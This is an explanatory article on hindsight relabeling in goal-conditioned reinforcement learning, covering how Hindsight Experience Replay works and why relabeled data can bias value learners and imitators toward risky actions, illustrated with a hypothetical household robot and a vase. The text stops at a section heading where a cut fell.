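# Hindsight relabeling and whether it teaches agents that outcomes equal intentions

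## What is hindsight relabeling, and what is the worry about it?

Hindsight relabeling is a method for training machines to reach goals. After an attempt ends, the training program replaces the goal the machine was given with one the attempt happened to achieve, then trains on the attempt as a success. Suppose a robot arm is told to push a box to a mark on a table and pushes it a few inches too far. The attempt failed, but it shows how to get the box to the place where it stopped, so the program trains on it as if that place had been the goal.

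Hindsight relabeling is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score (the reward). *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that most later work builds on. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the ubiquitous relabeling method for tasks that an agent either completes or does not. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots that take written instructions. If the instruction was to put a green container in a bowl and the robot put the tape there instead, the attempt is relabeled as a success at putting the tape in the bowl. The success rate of their physical robot rose from 0 to 56 percent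 within 160 practice attempts, compared with 22 percent without relabeling. *AgentHER* (2026) extends the idea to the failed attempts of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by alternating written reasoning with actions.

The worry starts from the way researchers explain hindsight relabeling. In OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation*, several of the technique's inventors wrote that agents learn by "pretending that a failure was what they wanted to do all along". They compared it to looking for a gas station and ending up at a pizza shop. The driver still doesn't know where to get gas, but now knows where to get pizza. Zhang and Stadie (2022) write in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* that the agent "may pretend post hoc" to have been aiming at the states it reached. A person who set out to do one thing, did another, and sincerely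 concluded that the second was the plan would never notice a mistake and would follow instructions poorly. Whether the training gives an agent a similar fault, or "pretend" is only a loose word for editing a table of data, depends on what the edit does.

### Goals and rare rewards

An agent works in steps. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, for instance the positions of the arm and the box, and takes an action, after which the state changes. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. An ordinary policy has a single task built in. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so that one network can produce different actions in the same state for different goals. In symbols, π(a | s, g) is the probability of taking action a in state s under goal g. The goal that the agent receives before it starts is the commanded goal, and the sequence of states and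 actions that follows is a run. (Papers also call it a trajectory, a rollout or an episode.)

The simplest reward for such an agent depends only on whether it has reached the goal. The agent gets −1 for every step at which the goal is unmet and 0 once it is met. Engineers would often prefer a reward that rises gradually as the agent gets closer, but such rewards are hard to write. For stacking blocks, the OpenAI team noted, the formula would have to account for how close the arm is to the block, whether it approaches from the right direction, whether the block has left the ground, and how far the block is from its target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried simpler rewards based on the distance between object and target, but no agent trained on them solved any of the tasks. Some agents learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced their reward.

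A yes-or-no reward avoids that trouble, but an agent that has never reached its goal has seen only −1, and a constant score gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, give the example of an agent that has to travel to an assigned city. If it would arrive there only by chance, it will hardly ever receive a reward, however many other cities it passes through. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, show that in a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance ε of a chosen goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. With six dimensions, halving ε therefore divides the chance by 64, and in their six-dimensional test ordinary goal-conditioned learning no longer worked at all.

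### How Hindsight Experience Replay works

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce their remedy with a hockey player who shoots at a net and sends the puck wide to the right. A standard algorithm concludes that these movements do not score, and learns little else. Yet the same movements would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, which is worth knowing if the next command asks for a shot in that direction. Their algorithm, Hindsight Experience Replay, turns this thought into a procedure:

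1. The program draws a commanded goal and a starting state, and the agent acts under that goal until the run ends.
2. The program scores every step against the commanded goal and stores it in the replay buffer, a large memory of past steps. Each entry holds the state, the goal, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. The program then picks an achieved goal, meaning a goal that the run in fact satisfied. In the simplest version this is the goal satisfied by the run's last state. It stores every step a second time, with the achieved goal in the place of the commanded one.
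4. For these second copies it recomputes the reward against the achieved goal, so that the run now contains a success.
5. The agent trains on random samples from the buffer, in which both kinds of copy are mixed.

For example, suppose an agent can flip one of three bits per step, and it starts at 000 with the commanded goal 111. It flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, passing through 100 and 110 and ending at 010. The three steps earn −1, −1 and −1 when scored against 111, but −1, −1 and 0 when scored against 010, where the run ended. The two copies of the run contain the same states and actions and differ only in the goal and the reward.

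The substitution is legitimate because the commanded goal influences what the agent does but not how the world responds. A puck struck in a given way slides the same distance whatever the player intended. A record that an action taken in one state led to another state therefore remains true under any goal. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. The program must also be able to recompute the reward for a new goal. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, built this feature into a public set of simulated robot tasks, which report a "desired goal" and an "achieved goal" separately at every step.

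An entry in the buffer has a slot for a goal but none for intention, and nothing marks whether the goal was set before the run or after it. The agent is therefore never told that the outcome was what it meant to do, but it also can't tell from the entry whether the goal was a command or a relabeled result. The buffer also keeps the original copies, so the agent still trains on runs scored against their commanded goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested several ways of choosing achieved goals and got the best results by drawing them from later moments of the same run, with four or eight relabeled copies for each original. Performance fell above eight because the originals had become too small a share of the data.

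In the full bit-flipping test, the agent starts from a random string of n bits and has to reach another random string within n steps. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent without help will almost never get a reward other than −1. The learning algorithm solved the task up to 13 bits (8,192 strings) without relabeling and up to 50 bits (about a million billion strings) with it.

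In the same paper, a simulated robot arm had three tasks: push a box to a target, strike a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The algorithm failed all three without relabeling and solved them almost perfectly with it. When the researchers moved the lifting policy to a physical arm, it succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with random errors added to its observations. Relabeling has since shown limits on harder tasks. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method, which trains on the separate stages of a task, consistently outperforms Hindsight Experience Replay on robot manipulation.

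### The goal map decides what counts

Step 3 of the procedure implicitly requires a rule for picking which of the many facts in a state make up the goal. This rule is the goal map, m. Its only formal requirement is that a state s must satisfy the goal m(s). For example, if a state is a point (x, y) and goals concern only the horizontal position, then m((x, y)) = x, and the program discards y.

In the robot-arm tasks, the state included the angle and speed of every joint and the position, rotation and speed of every object. The goal map kept only the three coordinates of the box or puck. A run succeeded if the object ended close enough to the target (within 7 centimetres in the evaluation of the pushing task). The box's orientation and the arm's final posture did not affect success. If there had been a glass of water on the table, the label would not have included what happened to it.

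Designers can choose which variables count as part of the goal. Plappert and colleagues offered several versions of a task in which a simulated hand turns a block. Some versions set only a target rotation and ignore the block's position, while another sets targets for both. Leaving variables out can also make agents much better at the task, at least as its designers defined it. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) compared goal maps on simulated manipulation tasks, using fixed collections of recorded runs. When the achieved goal was the entire state, so that success meant reproducing the arm's posture and speed as well as the cube's position, the average success rate was 24.5 percent. When the goal contained only the variables that the task scored, the rate was 60.6 percent. A version that let the user choose at test time which variables counted reached 55.0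 percent.

When goals are sentences, a labeler replaces the goal map. The labeler is a program, model or person that looks at the run and writes down what the agent achieved. *AgentHER* defines a label as valid if the run supports every factual claim in it and two language models acting as judges accept it with enough confidence. These conditions require a label to be true, but a true label can still omit most of what happened.

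### Two ways to learn from a relabeled run

In relabeled value learning, the agent uses relabeled runs to estimate how well each action serves each goal, then picks the action with the best estimate. Hindsight Experience Replay is the standard example. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses relabeled imitation, in which the agent makes no such estimates and trains to reproduce a run's actions when given the goal achieved in that run. The reasoning is that any run successfully demonstrates how to reach its own last state.

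In the three-bit run, the agent went from 000 to 010 by flipping the first bit, then the second, then the first again, so the two flips of the first bit cancelled out. An agent that imitates this run learns to begin with a useless flip, whereas one that estimates values can learn from other runs that flipping the second bit alone would have been enough.

### A hundred trips to the kitchen

In a hypothetical example, a household robot has recorded 100 trips that ended in the kitchen. On some it had been told to go to the kitchen, and on others it had been told to go elsewhere but ended up there. Two routes lead to the kitchen, and the short one passes a vase.

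| Route | Trips | Steps per trip | Vase broken | Vase intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Long | 20 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

On the short route the vase breaks half the time, at random, and on the long route it never breaks. The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If the goal map records only where the robot is, relabeling turns all 100 trips into successful examples of one goal, "be in the kitchen". If the map also records the vase, relabeling produces 60 successful examples of "be in the kitchen with the vase intact" and 40 of "be in the kitchen with the vase broken".

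### Four claims inside one worry

The complaint that "the agent learns that whatever happened was what it meant" contains at least four objections, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

The first is that the agent mistakes luck for skill. Of the 60 trips that left the vase intact, 40 took the short route. An intact vase on that route is a chance outcome, meaning one that the action doesn't reliably produce. But the label "in the kitchen with the vase intact" turns those 40 trips into demonstrations that the short route keeps the vase intact. Plappert and colleagues described an extreme case, an action that throws the agent into a random state and ends the run. In hindsight, the action looks like a perfect way to reach whatever state it led to, although they had not seen this problem stop training in practice. Blier and Ollivier later proved that Hindsight Experience Replay overrates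 actions of this kind, and that the error disappears when each action has only one possible result.

Another complaint is that the agent copies actions that did not contribute to the outcome. The long route takes three more steps than necessary to reach the kitchen, perhaps because the robot had gone to check a window. An agent that imitates those trips under the label "be in the kitchen" learns the detour too. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point to a starker case in robotics. If the task is to push a block to a target and the arm never touches the block, the block ends where it began. Relabeling then makes that spot the goal and gives a high reward to everything the arm did in the meantime. The arm contributed nothing to this outcome, and neither did luck, since the block would have stayed put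 every time.

The third claim is about what the label leaves out. If the goal map records only location, the 40 trips that broke the vase and the 60 that did not are equally good examples. The breakage is a side effect, a change that the agent causes but that is neither its goal nor a means to it, and the training data doesn't penalize it. Amodei and colleagues warned that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, so an agent may cause serious damage for a tiny gain, which here is a route three steps shorter. But an ordinary reward for reaching the kitchen, without relabeling, leaves out the vase just as completely, so anyone who makes this claim has to show that relabeling makes matters worse. It is a separate question whether an agent that foresees the breakage and takes the short route anyway intends the breakage or merely accepts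 it. Philosophers discuss this distinction as the doctrine of double effect.

Finally, the original instruction may stop mattering. Some of the 100 trips were failures in which the robot was told to go to the laundry but went to the kitchen. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, object that relabeled imitation "silently reinterpreted" such runs as successes at something else and lost the information they carried about the original goal. The agent then trains on a record with no failures. Hindsight Experience Replay is less exposed to this objection because it keeps a copy of each such run with the commanded goal and the bad score. Even for imitation, an obvious reply is that the goal in the slot always matches what the run achieved. Every example therefore shows a goal being fulfilled, which seems more likely to teach the agent to follow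 instructions than to ignore them.

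## Does relabeling mislead an agent that learns the value of its actions?

Relabeling misleads such an agent only when the results of its actions depend partly on chance. Risky actions then look safer than they are, and the agent may choose them for that reason. When each action has just one possible result, the agent can learn correct values for its actions from relabeled runs. Blier and Ollivier proved both claims, and robots made the predicted mistake in later experiments.

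### Why a relabeled record is still true

Relabeled value learning usually builds on Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a, g) for every state s, action a and goal g. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then does its best to reach g. Later rewards count for less, and with a discount factor γ of 0.95, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5 percent. Blier and Ollivier give a reward of 1 in a state that satisfies the goal and 0 elsewhere, which makes values easier to read than rewards of −1 and 0. If the agent is certain to reach a goal in five steps and the run ends there, the goal is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.774.

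The agent improves its estimates by replaying records from its memory. When a record shows that action a led from state s to state s′, the agent makes this change:

Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + η [ R(s, g) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g) ]

R(s, g) is the reward for being in state s when the goal is g. The next term is the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state, according to the agent's current estimates. The sum of these two terms is a new estimate of the action's value, based on the record. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error in brackets, and the learning rate η sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

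In a relabeled record, g is the achieved goal instead of the commanded one. The record is still accurate, because the goal doesn't affect how the world responds and the program recomputes R for the new goal. The update also uses the best next action for g, whatever the agent did next, so the agent can still learn that a first step was good even if the rest of the run went badly.

A collection of records can mislead even when each record is true, as a folder of only winning lottery tickets would. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Q-Learning as Knowledge Distillation*, state the condition that the collection has to meet. Among stored records that share a state, an action and a goal, each next state must occur about as often as it does in the world after that action in that state. In symbols, P(s′ | s, a, g) in the memory must match P(s′ | s, a) in the world. Levine and Feizi note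 that Hindsight Experience Replay breaks this condition when results are random.

### When every action has one result

Blier and Ollivier proved that Hindsight Experience Replay is unbiased in deterministic environments, where the state and action together determine the next state. Its updates are on average the ones that ordinary Q-learning would make. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that it sometimes tries every action. If the number of states is also finite, the true values are the only estimates that the updates leave unchanged on average.

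The proof is based on how often each combination of state, action, next state and goal appears in training. Relabeling could mislead the agent only if the goal on a record gave information about the next state beyond what the state and action give. In a deterministic environment it can't, because the state and action fully determine the next state. Relabeling therefore changes how often the agent trains on each combination of state, action and goal, but not what it learns from that training. The assumptions about reachability and exploration ensure that the agent trains on every combination at least sometimes.

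This covers many simulated robot tasks, including the ones Hindsight Experience Replay became known for. But whether an environment counts as deterministic depends on what the agent observes. If a draught that the robot can't sense determines whether a door slams, the door's behaviour is random given what the robot records.

The theorem also covers only one-step updates. Some algorithms learn faster by adding up the rewards from several recorded steps before using an estimate. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can distort values even where nothing is random. Suppose a robot heading for the kitchen takes the correct door and then stops to check a window. A five-step update counts that delay against the choice of door. The error comes from old actions chosen for other purposes. Wu and Chen restricted their study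 to deterministic environments to exclude the error that luck causes.

### The jump that always seems to work

Blier and Ollivier show how relabeling goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance, using a version of the random jump that Plappert and colleagues described. They take any environment with a finite number of states and add an action that sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random and freezes it there permanently. This action is nearly useless for reaching a particular goal, but they prove that Hindsight Experience Replay overestimates its value for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move.

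Suppose there are 100 states and the discount factor is 0.95. An agent frozen on its goal collects a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 19 one step earlier. The jump lands on the goal one time in 100, so its true value is 0.19. Among the stored jumps that carry this goal, every relabeled one landed on it, because the label was taken from where the agent landed, but only one in 100 of the commanded ones did. Blier and Ollivier relabeled 80 percent of their samples. With that share, and if the agent tries the jump equally often under every command, about 80 percent of the records show the jump succeeding. The agent then values the jump at 15.2, about 80 times its true value.

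A reliable walk to a goal six steps away, where the agent can then stay, is worth 14.7. With these numbers, the agent prefers jumping to walking whenever the goal is six or more steps away. The proof for the general case works the same way. The agent values frozen states correctly, since nothing random happens in them, but it overvalues the jump because the relabeled records make landing on the goal look more likely than it is.

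Blier and Ollivier tested this with an agent that moves through a four-dimensional space whose opposite edges join up. When they added the jump, the agent trained with Hindsight Experience Replay learned always to take it and failed at the task, while ordinary goal-conditioned learning succeeded. Without the jump, Hindsight Experience Replay learned faster than the alternatives, even though every movement still had random noise. So a little randomness need not do much harm. The damage is greatest when one risky action decides the outcome and the agent can't recover if it goes badly.

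### How failures drop out of the record

The cause is that the program picks the label after it has seen the outcome, so a run gets the label "reached g" only if it reached g. When the same action fails to reach g, the program labels that run with some other goal, and the data for g leave out the failure. In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias. Blier and Ollivier compare it to hindsight bias in people, who tend to think an outcome was more predictable once they know it happened.

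Schramm and colleagues also worked out the size of the distortion. Leaving out some details about timing and the original command, their formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(s′ | s, a, label g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(label g | s′) / P(label g | s, a)

Relabeling multiplies the apparent frequency of a result by this fraction. In the kitchen example, half of the trips by the short route leave the vase intact, so the chance that such a trip gets the label "in the kitchen with the vase intact" is 0.5 before the robot reaches the vase. The chance becomes 1 if the robot passes the vase without breaking it, and 0 if the vase breaks. The fraction is therefore 1 / 0.5 = 2 for an intact vase, which makes a 50 percent chance look like a certainty, and 0 / 0.5 = 0 for a broken one.

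The 40 trips that broke the vase are still in the memory, under the label "in the kitchen with the vase broken". For that goal, the short route looks certain to break the vase. An agent trained on relabeled runs alone would thus expect the short route to always produce whichever outcome it was told to produce, whether the vase intact or the vase broken. It would treat luck as something it controls, even though every record it learned from is true.

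### What the short route seems to be worth

Suppose a robot is told to reach the kitchen with the vase intact. The short route takes five steps and keeps the vase intact half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or 0.387. The long route takes eight steps and always keeps the vase intact, so it is worth 0.95⁸, or 0.663, and the robot should take it. But if the robot learns only from relabeled runs, it values the short route at 0.774, twice its true value, and the long route at 0.663. It therefore takes the short route and breaks the vase on half of its trips.

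Records that keep their commanded goal bring the estimate back down, because they include the failures. Suppose commanded trips by the short route succeed half the time, and this goal has r relabeled records of the route for each commanded one. The apparent success rate is then (r + 0.5) / (r + 1), and the route's estimated value is 0.774 times that.

| Records of the short route for this goal | Short route | Long route | Choice |
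|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded only | 0.387 | 0.663 | Long |
| 2 relabeled per commanded | 0.645 | 0.663 | Long |
| 4 relabeled per commanded | 0.696 | 0.663 | Short |
| 8 relabeled per commanded | 0.731 | 0.663 | Short |
| Relabeled only | 0.774 | 0.663 | Short |

The robot's choice flips at about 2.5 relabeled records per commanded one. The ratios of four or eight to one that Andrychowicz and colleagues found best count all goals together, but only the records for one goal matter here. If every trip had the command to keep the vase intact, half of the short trips would fail, and their relabeled copies would go to the other goal. Four copies per trip would then give two relabeled records per commanded one, and the robot would choose correctly, but eight copies would give four, and it would choose wrongly. Trips on which the robot was heading for the laundry and ended up in the kitchen raise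 the ratio further, because they add relabeled records for this goal and no commanded ones.

More practice doesn't remove the error, because each new trip adds its own relabeled copies and the ratio stays the same. Having goals that are points in a continuous space gives some protection, because a relabeled goal will almost never exactly match a commanded one. Schramm and colleagues prove that in this setting, if the agent keeps the goal it pursued separate from the goal it is scored on, learning still targets the correct values whenever the two goals match. But a neural network applies what it learns about one goal to others nearby, so they expect the bias to appear anyway.

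The bias affects only goals that include the chance event. If the label is just "in the kitchen", both routes always succeed, and 0.774 is the correct value for the short route. Adding the vase to the goal map is the natural way to make a robot take it into account, but it also exposes the robot to this error.

### Robots that ran the red light

Several of Schramm and colleagues' tests have the same structure as the kitchen example. In the simplest, a robot on a grid can take a long safe path or a short one through a square that has a 75 percent chance of stopping it. The agent trained with Hindsight Experience Replay overestimated its reward and took the short path, while ordinary Q-learning took the long one. In another test, a simulated car had to get past a traffic light that was red for four seconds out of every six, and with Hindsight Experience Replay it learned to run the red light.

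In a third task, the agent had to throw a ball to a target with a 50 percent chance of wind. Hindsight Experience Replay succeeded 55 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the corrected method that Schramm and colleagues propose. They also trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal by a short route that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, the robot trained without the correction drove into the obstacle repeatedly and succeeded about half the time, while the one trained with it hit the obstacle once, turned around and succeeded nearly every time. On the physical robot, the uncorrected method succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and the corrected method in 6 of 10, but that is too few trials to prove much on their own. When nothing blocked the route, both methods always succeeded.

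These agents were still pursuing the goals they had been given. The car, for example, had learned from the relabeled records that driving through a red light was a reliable way to reach its goal.

### Choosing the goal before looking at the outcome

The bias arises because the label depends on the outcome, so one way to remove it is to choose goals without regard to the outcome. But a run almost never achieves a goal picked at random, so rewards become scarce again, which is the problem relabeling was meant to fix. Blier and Ollivier avoid this shortage by noting that every state satisfies its own goal. Their method, δ-DQN, adds the reward for that goal directly instead of relying on a random draw to select it. It then passes values from state to state using goals drawn independently of the run. δ-DQN is unbiased even where results are random, and it learned the task with the random jump.

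δ-DQN is much weaker elsewhere. Each run now provides little information about the goals drawn for it, so estimates vary widely from one update to the next. The network must also represent values that are huge near a goal and tiny everywhere else. δ-DQN learned nothing on the task of pushing a box with a robot arm, which Hindsight Experience Replay solves easily. It also failed in versions of the joined-up space with more than 15 dimensions.

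Matthews and colleagues avoid picking goals altogether. Their network outputs a value for every goal at once, and each record, even of a failure, updates all the values. The outcome therefore doesn't affect which goals get updated, so the selection that causes the bias never happens, although the researchers' purpose was to extract more information from each run. Training with 512 goals was only 34 percent slower than training on one goal at a time. The method needs a list of goals short enough for the network to have an output for each. The network also did worse than simpler methods on some easy goals because it has to spread its capacity over all the goals, so the researchers trained a second, ordinary network alongside it to compensate.

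### Giving the missing failures more weight

Schramm and colleagues keep relabeling and correct for it with importance weights, which make some records count more than others. They have a formula for the distortion, so in principle the program could divide it out. But weighting can't restore failures that are missing entirely from a goal's records, so their method, USHER, draws some of the labels at random, which puts a few failures back.

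For example, suppose 100 records of the short route carry the label "in the kitchen with the vase intact", 90 assigned in hindsight and 10 at random. The vase is intact in all 90 of the hindsight records and in 5 of the 10 random ones, which makes 95 successes and 5 failures. USHER would give each success a weight of 0.526 and each failure a weight of 10, so that both groups count for 50 and the estimated success rate is the route's true rate of 50%.

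The example also shows the approach's weakness, because half of the estimate depends on five records. Schramm and colleagues limit how far the weights can stray from 1, which steadies the training but lets some bias back in. The program also has to learn how likely each goal is to become a label after each action, which raises the number of network evaluations per update to about 2.5 times that of Hindsight Experience Replay. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, so it doesn't cover the throwing task, where the wind was hidden, though USHER still did better there. On the standard robot-arm tasks, which are deterministic and so have no bias to correct, USHER matched Hindsight Experience Replay.

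Such weights are easy to get wrong. Schramm and colleagues argue that the proof behind an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, is faulty because it assumes that the next state is independent of the label, an assumption that relabeling violates.

Corrections of this kind are not routinely used. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *GCHR* that they usually require extra networks or planning, which adds computation and can make training unstable. Xu and colleagues (2026), whose robots follow written instructions, use a partial correction that depends only on the state and action at each step. They accept a small bias in return for much steadier estimates.

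### Mazes with random exits

The problem is worse when an agent learns from a fixed collection of runs and can't try out actions. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such collections typically don't record which goal a run was meant to reach. Without that record, the agent has no failures to reach a commanded goal to balance the lucky successes. Training programs commonly take some goals from later in the same run and others at random from the whole collection. The random goals restore some failures, as in USHER, but without the weights that would make those failures count enough.

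*OGBench* (2024), a public set of tests for agents of this kind, includes mazes that expose the weakness. Two "black holes" in the maze transport the agent to one of three exits at random. One exit is a dead end, which penalizes "lucky" optimism, as *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) explains. In one such maze, the six methods that *OGBench* tested succeeded between 4 and 44 percent of the time. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised the best score to about 50 percent. The same paper reports that an established method called HIQL scored 42 percent in a version with a simulated four-legged robot. Bae and colleagues list HIQL at 91 percent in a large maze without black holes, but the layouts differ, so luck may not explain the whole gap.

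Bae and colleagues use the term "path mirage" for a route that looks reliable because a few recorded runs succeeded on it by chance. To avoid such routes, they train a network to predict the next five steps from each state and mark the states where its predictions are least certain. A planner then evaluates each marked state by all the states that recorded runs reached from it, including the bad ones. Bae and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods on long, highly random tasks.

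But the planner can be too cautious. If any recorded branch leaves the agent unable to reach the goal, the formula gives the route an infinite cost, no matter how rare that branch is. A broken vase stays broken, so the planner would reject the short route to the kitchen even if the robot broke the vase on only one trip in 100. The short route would then be worth 0.766 and the long route 0.663, so the robot would be wrong to take the long one.

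## What does an agent learn by imitating its relabeled runs?

An agent that imitates its relabeled runs learns which actions tended to come before an outcome in its records. These may not be the actions most likely to produce that outcome. If the agent often took an action that works half the time and rarely took one that always works, it can learn to choose the less reliable action more often.

With enough data, an agent that imitates its relabeled runs learns to take each action as often as that action appears in the records for the same state and achieved goal. If the agent turned left in 30 of 100 such records, it will turn left 30 percent of the time when given that goal in that state.

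### The assumption behind copying

Copying a run makes sense if the run was a good way to reach its outcome. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption explicit. It treats relabeling as working out which task the run would have been the best way to do. That makes relabeling a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. If goals are final states and missing the goal carries an infinite penalty, the inferred goal is always the state where the run ended.

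They describe this step as inferring "the agent's intentions", which comes close to the worry that hindsight relabeling teaches agents that outcomes equal intentions. The inference depends on the premise that the agent did what it set out to do. If the goal map records whether the vase is broken, a robot that broke it by accident will look like one that meant to break it.

### How often the agent took an action, times how often it worked

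Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what the imitator learns when that premise fails. By Bayes' rule, its policy is:

π(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

P(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s, whatever its command was. P(g | s, a) is how often it then reached the goal g. P(g | s) is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Eysenbach and colleagues show that P(g | s, a) is a kind of Q-value, so the imitator favours actions that lead to the goal, but it also favours actions the agent took often.

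In the kitchen example, the robot took the short route on 80 of 100 trips, and that route breaks the vase half the time. The formula gives these results:

| Command | Weight of short route | Weight of long route | Takes short route | Breaks vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 80% | 40% |
| In the kitchen, vase intact | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 67% | 33% |
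| In the kitchen, vase broken | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 100% | 50% |

Adding the vase to the command helps only a little. The robot could keep the vase intact every time by taking the long route, but it still takes the short one on two trips in three because it took that route so often in the recorded trips. If it always picked the more probable route instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, it would take the short one every time and break the vase on half its trips. Recording 10,000 trips instead of 100 would not change these results if the proportions stayed the same.

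Unlike a value learner trained only on relabeled runs, the imitator doesn't mistake the short route for a safe one. The 40 trips that broke the vase drop out of the records for "vase intact", which correctly halves the weight of the short route. But the imitator also multiplies each route's success rate by how often the agent took that route in the recorded runs.

### Pooling runs that had different aims

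The habit comes from the averaging step, the first of two steps into which Eysenbach and colleagues split each round of relabeled imitation. This step pools all the actions the agent took in a state, whatever it was trying to do at the time. The second step, improvement, then gives more weight to the actions that led to the goal in question.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the improvement step produces a policy that does at least as well at its goal as the pooled policy. But the agent started with a separate policy for each goal, and the averaging step may have discarded much of what those policies had learned. For example, if a robot had already learned to take the long route when the vase mattered, averaging would mix those trips with all the trips on which the vase didn't matter.

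Value learning suits such a mixture better than imitation does, because it finds the best next action for the new goal, while imitation copies the action the agent took for the old one.

The harm from averaging depends on how much the goals overlap. If runs for different goals pass through different states, their actions aren't averaged together. If the goals require similar actions, pooling the runs even helps, because it gives the agent more examples of each action. Eysenbach and colleagues expect averaging to do harm when goals lead through the same states but require different actions there. They think this is more likely when the agent starts from many different places, has many different goals or acts in a highly random environment.

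### When another round makes the agent worse

The simplest example from Eysenbach and colleagues has one state and two equally common tasks, and an action is a point on a line. The agent starts with a reasonable policy for each task. After one round of relabeled imitation, its policies earn about 13 percent less reward than the original ones. They also prove that in some cases every further round lowers the chance of success, although Ghosh and colleagues had argued that repeating the procedure was necessary for good performance.

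In another example, the agent has three actions and three tasks. Only action 1 solves the first task. Action 1 solves the third task 30 percent of the time and action 3 solves it 40 percent of the time, so the best policy for that task always takes action 3. But attempts at the first task keep adding uses of action 1 to the pool, and some of those also solve the third task by chance. Repeated imitation finds the best policy for the first task but makes the policies for the other two worse than they were originally.

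The same decline can occur in the kitchen example. Suppose half the robot's commands are "go to the kitchen and keep the vase intact", and it already obeys them perfectly by always taking the long route. The other half are "go to the kitchen by way of the front door", which only the short route passes. In 200 trips, the vase survives all 100 long trips and 50 of the 100 short ones. A third of the trips labeled "vase intact" therefore took the short route, and the robot learns to take it a third of the time when told to keep the vase intact. If it repeatedly gathers 200 new trips and trains only on the latest batch, that share rises to a half, then three fifths, then two thirds. Its success rate on the vase command falls from 100 percent to 83, 75, 70 and then 67 percent, although every label is true.

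An unequal mix of commands has a similar effect. Eysenbach and colleagues tested an agent on a small map with two goals, commanding one nine times as often as the other. They computed each update exactly, so neither a shortage of data nor a weak network could explain the result. The agent found nearly the shortest path to the common goal but not to the rare one, because most actions in the pool led to the common goal.

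### Removing the habit from the formula

If the user cares about only one outcome, an easy remedy is to give the agent only that command while it collects data. The pool then contains only the policy for that outcome, and each round improves it. In the original kitchen example, the odds of short to long start at 4 to 1. If the robot is told only to keep the vase intact and trains only on its newest trips, the odds halve every round. After five rounds they are 1 to 8, and the robot breaks the vase on about 6 percent of its trips.

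When there are several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose training a second imitator that doesn't see the goal. It learns the agent's habit, P(a | s), and dividing the first imitator's policy by this one leaves only how well each action works. The program then multiplies the result by the agent's previous policy for the same goal. In the first round for the robot with the front-door commands, the short route makes up 1/3 of the successes and 1/2 of the pool, while the long route makes up 2/3 and 1/2. Dividing gives 2/3 and 4/3, which correctly shows that the long route is twice as reliable. The robot's previous policy for protecting the vase gave the short route a probability of zero, so the new one does too.

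Eysenbach and colleagues also had to discard some relabeled runs to prove that this method approaches the best policy. They kept a run only if the agent would have been about as likely to produce it under the achieved goal as under the commanded one. They left this filter out of their experiments because the method worked without it.

The correction produced a median gain of only 3 percent on the tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used. When the researchers made the data lopsided, the median gain rose to 149 percent where the recorded agent had taken a deliberately poor action 95 percent of the time, and to 62 percent where the goals came from a narrow part of the usual range. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the standard tests are "accidentally easy" for imitation because their data are so evenly spread. A household robot's data would probably be less even, since people ask for some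 things far more often than others.

### Gambles that more data cannot fix

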